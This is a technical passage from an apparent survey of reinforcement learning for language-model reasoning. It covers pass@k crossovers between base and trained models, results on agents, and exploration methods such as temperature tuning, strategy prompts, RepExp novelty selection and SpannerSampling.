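In the first two models, token entropy and answer entropy moved in opposite directions. A model can vary the wording and order of its steps while reaching the same answer more often, so high token entropy is weak evidence that it is trying different solutions. Lower answer entropy isn't necessarily bad, because if a question has only one correct answer, a model that is always right will always give that answer.

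### Replies from the other side

Wen and colleagues argue that ordinary pass@k overstates base models' ability because it counts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version using CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k with enough attempts, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. This held even when a solution counted only if the judge approved it on every reading.

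Wen and colleagues also offer an explanation of how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's responses contain correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 10% for faulty reasoning. The average reward is then 0.26. In a large group of rollouts, the average GRPO advantage is +1.46 for responses with correct reasoning and −0.36 for the others, so training favours correct reasoning. They prove that this holds whenever correct reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to produce the right answer.

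The proof applies to reasoning that already appears in the model's samples, so it is compatible with sharpening. The experimental result is the stronger challenge to Yue and colleagues, but it comes from one pair of models and only two tests of 30 problems each. The trained model's advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to DAPO's training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

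The judge may also favour the trained model somewhat, because it requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate. A solution that skips steps can fail even if its approach is right. Still, Wen and colleagues' manual checks found that the base model repeatedly reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The crossings on AIME are therefore poor evidence of lost reasoning ability, though those in programming are stronger evidence.

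ProRL replied instead that earlier experiments stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. Its method trains for much longer, on varied tasks, and periodically resets the reference model in the KL penalty to a recent version of the policy. In the closed-form solution, a single stage of training can multiply the odds of a correct response by at most exp(1/β). After a reset, the next stage can multiply them again, so responses that were too rare to justify their KL penalty can become worthwhile. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL reported new reasoning patterns but also some loss in pass@k.

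In Wu and colleagues' counts, ProRL-1.5B-v2 made 39 of its 48 gains outside mathematics, which is consistent with its developers' view that there is more to discover where the base model has had less training. But it also lost 113 questions outside mathematics, so a broader choice of subjects didn't prevent a net loss on these tests. Four of ProRL's eight authors also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*.

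More training steps don't reliably help. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a ProRL model, and the model's scores stagnated and then fell. A version trained with more rollouts per prompt kept improving. In a separate DAPO run on ProRL's base model, Wu and colleagues found that the number of olympiad problems gained fell from 13 at step 30 to five at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, coverage was higher than the base model's at some intermediate checkpoints but lower by the end. Comparing only the final model with the base model can miss such gains, which a developer may be able to keep by saving intermediate checkpoints.

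### Agents that act over several turns

Results differ for agents, which take an action, observe its effect and then choose another. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and trained it on 200 questions. They tested it on 100 others that require two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With one attempt per question, the trained model scored 33.5% and the base model 36.3%, but with 64 attempts the trained model led by 81% to 77%.

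That lead consists of five questions gained and one lost. With six changed questions, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. The base model could also fail a question 64 times and still have a success rate of several percent on it, so the result doesn't establish that it was unable to solve the questions gained. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions gained three and lost seven, the opposite of Wu and colleagues' result in mathematics. The fine-tuned model's searches were much less varied, with 15 distinct sequences in 64 attempts instead of 40, so imitation can also narrow the range of searches a model tries.

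*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026) provides broader evidence from experiments with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on programming with test feedback, tool use, database queries and a navigation game called FrozenLake. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as k grew to 128. The pattern also held for two other training algorithms, for two models from other families, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic command-line tasks.

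The advantage depended on how many turns the agent was allowed. The table gives pass@8 for Qwen3-4B and its GRPO-trained version:

| Task (maximum turns) | Base, 25% of turns | Trained, 25% | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Programming (10) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Tool use (24) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
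| Database queries (10) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

Zhu and colleagues traced this to recovery from mistakes. When they put both models in the same intermediate situations, the trained model chose the better next action in only 43% of cases in FrozenLake and 47% in programming. After they introduced an error, the figures rose to 66% and 67%. From those positions, the trained model also finished the task more often than the other model (51% versus 39% in FrozenLake, and 39% versus 23% in programming). An agent with few turns left has little time to recover from mistakes.

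### Why agents might differ

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a task takes 30 decisions, and the base model errs 20% of the time at each one. If it recovers from a quarter of its errors, it completes the task in 0.8% of attempts. If training raises the recovery rate to three-quarters, the model completes the task in 21% of attempts, even though it errs just as often. With 128 attempts, the base model would have a 62% chance of at least one success and the trained model nearly 100%.

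On Terminal-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found that the base model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. Over a whole successful run, however, the trained model's responses were about e^228 (or 10^99) times more probable under the trained model than under the base model. This ratio overstates the difference in ability because it applies to the exact wording of one run, and the base model could complete the task in other ways.

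Feedback from the environment may also matter. In single-answer mathematics, everything in a response comes from the model, whereas an agent can act on new information from an error message or a search result. More attempts can't always make up for having fewer turns. If a model can search only once per attempt, it can't use the result to write a second query, no matter how many attempts it gets. Training can reward good use of feedback even if the model rarely used it well at first.

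But the agents may differ less than they appear to on the curves. In the invented example, the base model would almost catch up by 1,000 attempts, but Zhu and colleagues stopped at 128. They also tested the models at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9, after training at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off. The base model may therefore have been unable to take some actions in the test that were available during training. A test with more attempts and the sampling settings used in training would help show whether training found new solutions or made long sequences of familiar actions more reliable.

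### What crossing curves prove

When a base model overtakes its trained version at k attempts per question, it solves more of the test questions with that many attempts and those sampling settings. This matters to anyone who can check thousands of answers automatically, because the base model may find solutions that the trained one misses. The trained model is usually better for someone who reads only the first answer.

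A crossing doesn't establish an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can do. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), which develops a statistical test for crossings, interprets them as evidence of how training redistributes probability across prompts. A trained model can solve some questions that the base model missed and still fall behind because it now misses a larger number that the base model solved. With more attempts, it might solve those too. The absence of a crossing doesn't prove that a solution is new either, because the base model might need only a few more attempts to find it.

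The evidence also comes mostly from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family. Reinforcement learning could add more or fewer new solutions in larger models. A stronger base model already solves more of the questions on existing tests, so fewer remain for training to add, but it may also solve hard problems often enough for training to build on those successes.

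DeepSeek is one leading laboratory that has published such a comparison for its own model. According to Wen and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath* was the first paper to report that reinforcement learning improved pass@1 without a matching improvement in pass@k, though Yue and colleagues note that it covered only one instruction-tuned model and two mathematics benchmarks. NVIDIA, by contrast, reported that reinforcement learning improved AceReason-Nemotron's pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, with a persistent lead over the base model on recent programming problems. Wu and colleagues found no such lead for the 7-billion-parameter version at 2,048 attempts, where it solved 83 of 131 of those problems and its base model solved 84. Outside researchers can make these checks only when a developer releases the model from both before and after reinforcement learning.

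## Raising temperature, drawing more samples and varying prompts

Before changing the model or the reward, a developer whose rollouts contain no correct answers can raise the temperature, draw more rollouts per prompt, or reword the prompt so that the model tries other approaches. Each of these can make a rare correct answer more likely to appear, but how much it helps depends on why the answer is rare.

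### What temperature does to a long answer

Sampling at temperature T divides each token's raw score, called a logit, by T before the softmax. For any two tokens a and b, this gives

log(P(a) / P(b)) = (logit of a − logit of b) / T

Temperature divides the log-odds between tokens by T. Raising T from 1 to 2 shrinks odds of 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, and a higher temperature raises the probability of unlikely tokens relative to likely ones, whether they are good or bad.

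Suppose a correct answer needs three unusual tokens, each with probability 0.01, and 1,000 routine tokens, each with probability 0.999. Suppose also that each token has only one alternative.

| Temperature | Each unusual token | Each routine token | All 1,000 routine tokens | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 99.90% | 37% | 3.7 × 10^−7 |
| 1.1 | 1.5% | 99.81% | 15% | 5.3 × 10^−7 |
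| 1.2 | 2.1% | 99.68% | 4.2% | 4.1 × 10^−7 |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 99.0% | 0.005% | 4.2 × 10^−9 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 96.9% | 3 × 10^−12 % | 2 × 10^−17 |

A temperature of 1.1 makes the answer 44% more likely, which is close to the largest gain possible with any single temperature here. At a temperature of 2, the three unusual tokens together become about 760 times more likely, but the model gets the routine tokens wrong so often that the whole answer becomes 16 billion times less likely.

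Real models have many more alternatives at each step, so raising the temperature does more harm. If the remaining 0.1% of probability were spread evenly over 100,000 other tokens, a temperature of 2 would cut a routine token's probability to 9%, and even a temperature of 1.1 would make the whole answer less likely. But a real answer is often still correct when worded differently, so not every departure from the routine tokens makes it wrong.

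Raising the temperature for only the three unusual tokens would work far better. With those at a temperature of 2 and the rest at 1, the answer would appear about once in 3,600 samples. Nobody knows in advance which tokens matter, but as a rule of thumb, *Let it Calm* (2025) suggests starting each response at a high temperature and lowering it as the response grows. A model's next-token probabilities are usually more spread out near the start, where the tokens determine the approach. In one test, branching early in a response gave better majority-vote answers than branching late.

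### Evidence on temperature

Experiments also find that the useful temperature range is narrow. Yue and colleagues found that their base model did worse above a temperature of 1.0 as its text became less coherent, while the trained model stayed fairly stable. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared training temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for reinforcement learning on code with an 8-billion-parameter model. The lower temperatures kept entropy steadier but gave worse results. High temperatures can destabilise training by making entropy grow uncontrollably.

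The best temperature also varies between responses. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) describes GRPO runs at temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and calculates the temperature at which each rollout would have been most likely. This temperature was well below 1.5 for most rollouts sampled at 1.5, and well above 0.9 for most sampled at 0.9. High-reward rollouts clustered around different values from low-reward ones, so one fixed temperature is unlikely to suit every response.

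Sampling at several temperatures may solve more problems than sampling at one. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Qwen3-4B solved different subsets of the AIME 2025 problems at different temperatures, even with 1,024 samples at each. Every temperature solved the easy problems, so the subsets differed in the hard ones. Some differences would occur by chance, so a fair test compares several temperatures with a single temperature given the same total number of samples.

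To test whether less random output explains the coverage lost in reinforcement learning, Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the base model at temperature 0.6. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9 and raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to about 0.47. Its pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still led at large k, so lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage.

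Raising the temperature is more reliable for making a model fail. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this for prompts that have become so easy that every rollout is correct and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. A 32-billion-parameter model already trained with reinforcement learning gave only correct responses to 74.8% of training prompts at a temperature of 1.0, but to only 34.8% at 1.2. The paper's method, ERPO, raises a prompt's temperature slightly each time all its rollouts are correct, until some fail again.

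ERPO raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 30.7% to 31.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 41.8% to 42.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. With the smaller model, giving all-correct groups a small positive advantage did about as well, at 32.1%, so some of that gain does not require a higher temperature. ERPO leaves the temperature unchanged on prompts where every rollout fails.

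For each prompt, *TGRL* (2026) samples one group of rollouts at a low temperature and another at a high temperature. If the high-temperature group earns more reward, the method credits the tokens whose probabilities depend most on temperature. It raised a model's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, by 197 points. But the signal is the difference in reward between the groups, which is zero if both fail completely.

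### More rollouts per prompt

If a correct answer has a 0.1% probability per rollout, going from 8 rollouts to 512 raises the chance of sampling it at least once from 0.8% to 40%. If its probability is one in a million, 512 rollouts give only a 0.05% chance.

Drawing more rollouts raises the chance of a GRPO update by more than it raises the average size of the update. Bay and Yearick's formula gives an update multiplier of 0.33 for one success among eight rollouts, but only 0.04 for one among 512. For the answer with a probability of 0.1%, going from eight to 512 rollouts makes an update about 50 times as likely but increases the average multiplier only about sevenfold.

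Larger groups may also protect correct answers that the model already gives. When training changes the probabilities of sampled responses, it can also make correct responses outside the sample less likely. According to *BroRL*'s analysis, this effect shrinks as the number of rollouts per prompt grows, so the total probability of correct answers tends to rise. The run that kept improving after ProRL's had stalled used 512 rollouts per prompt instead of 16. *BroRL* concludes that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from using too few rollouts.

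Yue and colleagues tested a smaller increase, from 8 rollouts per prompt to 32. Pass@128 improved, but the base model still overtook the trained one at large k. Because they kept the number of prompts per step the same, each step took more compute, which limited them to 220 steps. Pass@1 was still improving at that point. Longer training had reduced coverage in their other runs, so some of the gain in pass@128 may come from stopping early. The experiment doesn't rule out larger benefits from hundreds of rollouts.

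### Entropy bonuses and looser clipping

Developers can also change the training objective so that the policy stays more random. An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient c, to the objective. If the objective also includes a KL penalty and the entropy is that of whole responses, the best policy is

target(y) ∝ base(y)^(β/(β + c)) × exp(reward(y) / (β + c))

The bonus flattens the distribution because it raises the base model's probabilities to a power below 1, whereas power sampling uses a power above 1. If every response the model is likely to sample has a reward of zero, this flattening is the only change to the base model's distribution. Suppose a base model puts 90% of its probability on one sensible response and spreads the rest evenly over 10^12 incoherent ones. If c is a tenth of β, the sensible response's share falls to 37%, and if c equals β, it falls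 to 0.0003%. In practice, bonuses are usually applied to each token separately, so they follow this formula only loosely.

An entropy bonus is better suited to preserving methods that already work than to finding new ones. If a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by geometry 40%, training on small groups of samples can drift toward using only one method. A bonus can slow that drift, but it doesn't indicate which untried method would succeed.

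Looser clipping also helps only after a response succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. GRPO's clipping rule stops an update from raising a rewarded token's probability further once it has grown by a set factor, often 1.2. A token that starts at 1% would then need at least 22 updates to reach 50%. DAPO raises the limit to 1.28, which reduces the minimum to 16 updates, so rare tokens in successful responses can become common sooner.

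In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested an entropy bonus and looser clipping in separate runs, on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. The run with the entropy bonus also used a KL penalty. None of the runs solved a noticeably larger share of problems at least once in eight attempts than ordinary GRPO did. Entropy rose sharply with both techniques.

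They attribute the rise under looser clipping to updates on rare correct responses, which contain tokens that the model considers unlikely. One or a few updates can't make the whole response likely, but they can greatly raise the probability of some of its tokens, especially words such as "Wait" and "maybe" that often signal a change of direction. Many different continuations can follow such words, so the model becomes less certain without learning the solution. Repeated updates make this worse.

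These problems were very hard, but the model could solve some of them even before reinforcement learning. In a separate evaluation, it solved 7% within 16 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the problems raised that to 33%. The experiment therefore shows that entropy bonuses and looser clipping added little to what the model could discover through ordinary training.

Qu and colleagues also tried rewarding pass@k directly, which made results worse as k increased. Their version gives credit to wrong attempts when another attempt in the group succeeds. With eight attempts, one of them correct, and k = 4, each wrong attempt receives 43% as much reward as the correct one. If all eight fail, every reward is still zero. Rewarding wrong attempts can keep a model from settling on one approach too soon, but it weakens the signal from a rare success.

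Randomness may still be useful in training. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that models have performed well both with and without entropy bonuses. They also observe that temperature and entropy bonuses mainly vary individual tokens, so a model can produce many versions of a solution that all follow the same strategy.

### Why a prompt can do more

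A prompt can change the strategy itself. If each response follows one strategy, the probability of a correct answer is

P(answer) = sum over strategies s of P(s) × P(answer given s)

Suppose a model tries a certain strategy once in 10,000 attempts, the strategy works 20% of the time, and no other strategy works. The model then succeeds once in 50,000 attempts. If a prompt names the strategy, and the model always uses it and carries it out equally well, the model succeeds once in five attempts. The prompt changes only which strategy the model chooses, whereas a high temperature also causes more errors as the model carries the strategy out.

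Prompts can help even when the developer doesn't know which strategy is right. If the right one is on a list of 1,000 and each rollout's prompt suggests one at random, the success rate is 0.02%. The first success takes 5,000 attempts on average, a tenth of the original number.

But the right strategy has to be on the list, and the model has to be able to use it. If the model reaches a correct answer only once in a million attempts when told to use a strategy, prompting it with that strategy every time hardly helps. A prompt can also do harm by steering the model away from an approach that already worked. To deal with these difficulties, one recent method has the model propose strategies for each problem, while another uses the same short list of instructions for every problem.

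### Strategies proposed by the model

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) presents SGE, a method designed for agents that receive a reward only if they complete the whole task. At each turn, the model writes a short strategy and then an action based on it. SGE also makes the strategies more varied.

First, it samples the strategy at a higher temperature than the rest of the response (1.2 versus 0.7 on programming tasks). If all three unusual tokens in the earlier example belonged to the strategy, these settings would make the answer about 25 times as likely as it would be at a temperature of 1 throughout. But the probability of an unusual token in the code itself would fall from 1% to 0.14%.

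Second, during training only, SGE sometimes shows the model a strategy from an earlier attempt at the same task. In a quarter of cases it shows a failed strategy and asks the model to critique it and propose a better one. For programming, it can include the error messages and failed tests. In most of the environments it also shows successful strategies, but less often.

Szot and colleagues first measured how many training tasks the base model could solve, doubling the number of attempts until the result stopped rising. On 606 hard programming problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct levelled off at 69% after 2,048 attempts per problem. With one attempt per problem, the best ordinary reinforcement learning method they tested solved 64%, while SGE solved 73%, exceeding the base model's plateau.

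SGE also beat the base model's plateau with a single attempt on LangR, a set of simulated household tasks. On AndroidWorld, which involves operating a phone, and AppWorld, which involves calling software tools, it solved more tasks than the base model only when it also had many attempts.

The improvement carried over to tasks outside the training set:

| Unseen tasks, one attempt | Base model | GRPO | SGE |
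|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| AndroidWorld | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| LangR | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| AppWorld | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The GRPO runs used the same strategy prompt, and in a separate programming test the prompt made little difference to ordinary GRPO. These gains therefore come from the mixed temperatures and the reflection on earlier attempts. Removing either one made training less effective on a harder subset of the programming problems, and reflecting on failed strategies helped more than reflecting on successful ones.

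SGE produced more varied behaviour as well as more varied text. When Szot and colleagues counted two programs as different only if they failed different sets of tests, SGE's programs still varied more than GRPO's. Adding an entropy term to GRPO's advantages made the tokens more random, but this method never passed the base model's plateau. It caps the entropy term at half the size of the advantage, so the term is zero when all the rollouts in a group fail and the advantages are zero. Training with a bonus for novel outputs also did not pass the plateau on programming.

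This is some of the best evidence that changing how a model samples can extend what training finds. The comparison with the base model isn't entirely even, though, because the base model's 2,048 attempts were independent, while SGE could use earlier failures and test results. Giving the base model the same reflection prompts, with no further training, would show how much the prompts contribute by themselves. SGE also depends on the model being able to generate useful ideas. A model with 600 million parameters scored close to zero on the harder subset with or without SGE, while models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved.

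### Fixed instructions, distilled back into the model

*Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) presents ICE, a method that uses five fixed instructions for solving mathematics problems. The instructions are general, such as working backwards, looking for symmetry or splitting the problem into independent parts. In each group of eight rollouts, five add one instruction each to the problem and three use the plain problem. The three plain rollouts limit the possible harm, because they keep a response's average probability per rollout from falling below three-eighths of what it would be if all eight used the plain problem.

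They found the instructions by having stronger models solve 250 training problems and grouping the solutions into ten strategies. They then had Qwen3-4B try another 250 problems with each strategy, and chose the five strategies that together solved the most. The exact choice mattered little, since the best set of five solved 235 of the 250 problems and the worst solved 227.

At test time, nobody knows which instruction suits a new problem, so the model has to do well without one. ICE therefore trains the model with reinforcement learning and self-distillation at the same time. Reinforcement learning improves its responses to prompts with instructions, and self-distillation makes the correct responses more likely when the model sees the problem alone. Using only correct responses seems important, because in a single run without this filter, accuracy was 13% lower in relative terms than with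 ordinary DAPO.

The results on five mathematics benchmarks, with no instructions at test time, were mixed:

| Model and response limit | Base model | DAPO | ICE with distillation | Training runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4,096 tokens | 20.1% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,192 tokens | 20.2% | 28.7% | 29.7% | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4,096 tokens | 28.0% | 36.1% | 34.5% | 3 |

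The first improvement is 1.2 percentage points, a 5% relative gain, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.6 points. Dilkes and colleagues say this estimate is probably a little high, because they chose this version of the method partly based on one of the runs. With the longer limit, results varied too much between runs for a one-point gain to be strong evidence of improvement. Without distillation, the gain in the first row was only about half a point and could easily be due to chance.

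The instructions' effect on the base models may explain why the larger one didn't benefit. On four of the benchmarks, with 120 problems in total, adding the instructions raised the smaller model's pass@256 from 51.2% to 54.4%, which is about four more problems. It lowered the larger model's pass@256 from 63.3% to 55.8%, which is about nine fewer. However, the length limit cut off 22% of the larger model's responses before training, so a longer limit might have changed the result.

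ICE improved the smaller model's accuracy but didn't widen its coverage. Without instructions, the model's pass@256 was 47.5% after ICE training, compared with 48.3% after DAPO and 51.2% for the base model. Adding the instructions at test time raised the ICE-trained model's score to 50.8%. Varied prompts can therefore supply useful training examples even if the trained model, used without them, solves fewer problems in 256 attempts than the base model.

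### Choosing among the three

A small test before training can show which change is worth making. For example, a developer could take a few hundred hard training problems and draw 256 samples per problem under each of three options: the usual settings, 64 samples at each of four temperatures, and 32 samples under each of eight prompts. Running the first option twice would help gauge how much the results vary by chance. Because each option uses the same number of samples, an increase in the number of problems solved would not be due to a larger sampling budget.

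Drawing more rollouts is the simplest choice when the usual settings already produce occasional successes. When successes are far rarer than one per group, more rollouts are a poor use of computing power, and the developer should look for a way to raise the success rate instead.

It makes sense to start with a temperature near 1 and adjust it in small steps. A higher temperature is useful if it increases pass@k, where k is the number of rollouts planned for training, without making many more responses incoherent or too long. If it helps only at the start of a response, the developer can raise the temperature for that part alone. The training update should calculate each token's probability at the temperature used to sample it, as SGE does. Otherwise, the update treats the samples as if they came from a different policy.

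Varied prompts make more sense when the failed responses differ in wording but repeat the same approach. Some rollouts should keep the plain prompt, and if the final model will run without instructions, training should include a step like ICE's distillation. For problems with a known solution, the developer can name the right strategy in the prompt and sample again. If the model succeeds, it was failing to choose the strategy, and better prompts may be enough. If it still fails, it probably can't carry out the strategy and needs help with the steps.

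## Searching and selecting among candidate answers

If no prompt or temperature makes good answers common, a developer can still generate many candidates and choose which ones to check, or which partial answers to continue. Some of these methods reduce the number of labels needed to find a good answer in a given pool of samples, while others reduce the number of samples needed to produce one.

Needing fewer labels saves a lot of money when an expert charges $50 for each one, as in the earlier example. When a program can check answers at almost no cost, a selection rule can be wasteful because it may require many more samples than checking responses one by one until one is correct.

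### A score for novelty

A selection rule needs some measure of how much a response differs from those already checked. One common choice is the elliptical score:

score(h) = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hⱼhⱼᵀ over earlier responses

Here h is a list of numbers describing the new response's features, and each hⱼ does the same for an earlier response. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive constant that makes Σ invertible. Each earlier response makes Σ larger in the direction of its hⱼ, so new responses in that direction score lower.

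Suppose there are only two features, one for how algebraic a solution is and one for how geometric, and that λ = 1. After three purely algebraic solutions, each with features (1, 0), Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response with features (a, b) then scores a²/4 + b². Responses with equal scores lie on an ellipse, hence the name. Adding one purely geometric solution, with features (0, 1), changes the formula to a²/4 + b²/2.

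| New response | Features | Score after three algebraic solutions | Score after adding a geometric one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mixed | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Geometric | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If a linear model predicts rewards from features, the uncertainty of its prediction is proportional to the square root of the score. After three algebraic solutions, the prediction for a geometric one is therefore twice as uncertain as for another algebraic one, so a label on the geometric solution is more informative. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses the score to encourage varied responses where no program can check the answer, and describes it as how much a response influences the fit of such a model.

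Nothing in the formula depends on whether a response is correct. Gibberish can score very highly.

### Selecting from a pool

RepExp, which Jens Tuyls and colleagues introduced in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, takes its features from the language model's own last-layer hidden states, the numbers the network computes just before it predicts the next token. RepExp averages these over the response, compresses them to 512 numbers with a random projection, and subtracts the average over the pool. It picks the first response at random, then repeatedly adds the response with the highest score and updates Σ until it has as many responses as the developer is able to check.

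Tuyls and colleagues compared RepExp with checking responses from the same pool in random order, using 6,400 responses per question on most tasks. They measured verifier efficiency, which is higher when the verifier checks fewer responses before finding a correct one. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved verifier efficiency by more than 50% on two mathematics benchmarks, a programming benchmark and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The gains tended to be largest on hard questions. On the hardest Game of 24 questions, Phi-4 needed about a third as many checks with RepExp as with random order.

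Weaker models benefited less from RepExp. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, it made no difference or hurt performance, perhaps because a weak model's hidden states don't distinguish useful differences from trivial ones. RepExp also gave no improvement on a pool sampled at temperature 1.5. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent responses looked novel and used up the checks.

The largest gain was in protein design, where properly testing a candidate requires laboratory work. From pools of 2,048 generated sequences, random selection needed 240 checks on average to find a plausible protein and RepExp needed 6.7. But "plausible" meant a high confidence score from a program that predicts protein structure, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the proteins would work in a laboratory.

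A selection rule can't find a correct answer unless the pool contains one. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a pool of 6,400 responses almost certainly contains a correct answer. At one success in 10,000, the chance is 47%, and at one in a million it is 0.6%. Tuyls and colleagues say that selecting from a pool reduces the number of checks needed but doesn't reduce computation.

They also tried using the score during generation, which could in principle reduce the number of samples. Their method favors candidate tokens that would take the response in a direction earlier responses had not explored. On 200 hard MATH questions, it solved fewer than ordinary sampling at small budgets, but more once the budget passed roughly 500 to 640 responses. This is an early result for one model on one benchmark, and the method needs at least one extra pass through the network for each token.

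### Novelty bonuses in training

Selection leaves the model unchanged. To train it, Tuyls and colleagues multiplied the elliptical score by 0.01 and added it to the GRPO reward. They computed Σ from the rollouts in the current group, so the bonus measures how unusual a rollout is within its group and never exceeds 0.01.

Such a small bonus has little effect in a group with both right and wrong answers, but it can have a large effect when every answer is right, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven of eight correct rollouts are alike and one is different, the bonus is the only source of variation in reward. After normalisation, the unusual rollout has an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only correct one in the group.

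The same thing would happen in a group where every answer is wrong, so the update would strongly reinforce an unusual mistake. Tuyls and colleagues found that giving bonuses to such groups hurt performance, so they left those bonuses out. The method therefore provides no signal on a prompt where every rollout fails. It mainly preserves variety among answers that already work, which could still help with harder prompts because all prompts share the same parameters.

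They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the bonus. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model did in 256. When given many attempts per problem, the ordinary GRPO model did worse than the base model, as in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, while the model trained with the bonus matched or exceeded the base model up to 256 attempts. The base model also assigned lower probability to this model's responses to MATH questions than to the ordinary GRPO model's.

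The AIME result is less certain than it sounds because the test has only 30 problems, and Tuyls and colleagues used the same problems to choose the checkpoint, although they did so for every method. The likelihood comparison included wrong answers, so it shows that the responses were unusual but not that the model had found new solutions. Each training step also took 37% longer in their tests on MATH.

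Other novelty bonuses have done worse. Zhai and colleagues rewarded their search agent for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. With 64 attempts per question, the agent trained with this bonus solved four questions that the base model missed and missed three that the base model solved. Without the bonus, it gained five and lost one. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the results show no sign that the bonus helped.

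A stronger novelty bonus can damage abilities that the reward doesn't test. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, added such a bonus to DAPO using random network distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a fixed random one and treats a large error as a sign of novelty. Answers became more varied, but mathematical accuracy fell slightly and scores on general benchmarks dropped below the base model's.

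Their remedy is to train two models. An explorer receives the bonus only for correct answers, because rewarding every novel answer led to what they call "novel garbage". They keep the shortest acceptable solution to each problem the explorer solves, up to 500 in total, and fine-tune a separate student on them. The student then trains with an ordinary correctness reward. For three models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one round of this process achieved a higher average score across five mathematics benchmarks than DAPO run for four times as many steps. The explorer still has to sample a correct answer before it can supply any solutions for fine-tuning.

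### SpannerSampling

RepExp is a simplified version of SpannerSampling, the algorithm from Foster and colleagues that keeps the number of labels independent of coverage. The setting is linear, as in their lower bound, meaning that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its d features and the learner must learn the weights. The algorithm compares pairs of responses using the difference between their features.

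1. Build a spanner, which is a small set of labelled pairs that together span the directions a good policy is likely to need. For each prompt, draw many pairs from the base model, and label a pair only if its elliptical score is above a threshold.
2. Fit the weights to all the labels collected so far by least squares.
3. Truncate the fitted reward. Wherever a pair's score is above the threshold, treat the predicted difference in reward as zero.
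4. Draw responses from the base model and accept each with probability proportional to exp(predicted reward difference / β). Label the accepted response and an ordinary one from the base model, add them to the data, and return to step 2.

The first step saves labels because scores fall as the set grows. In the two-feature example, with a threshold of 0.3, repeated pairs that differ by (1, 0) score 1, 1/2, 1/3 and then 1/4, so the algorithm labels the first three and skips the rest. If every pair differs by either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the algorithm needs at most six labels, however many pairs it examines.

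Truncation keeps the number of draws manageable. Where there is little data, the fitted weights might wrongly predict a very high reward for some type of response. Without truncation, Step 4 would then search for that type, which could be far rarer under the base model than the good responses are. With truncation, accepting one response usually takes a number of draws on the order of the coverage coefficient C.

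For rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm gets within ε of the best value of the KL-penalised objective with a number of labels and samples on the order of

labels: d² / (β × min(ε, β))
samples: (C / β²) × labels²

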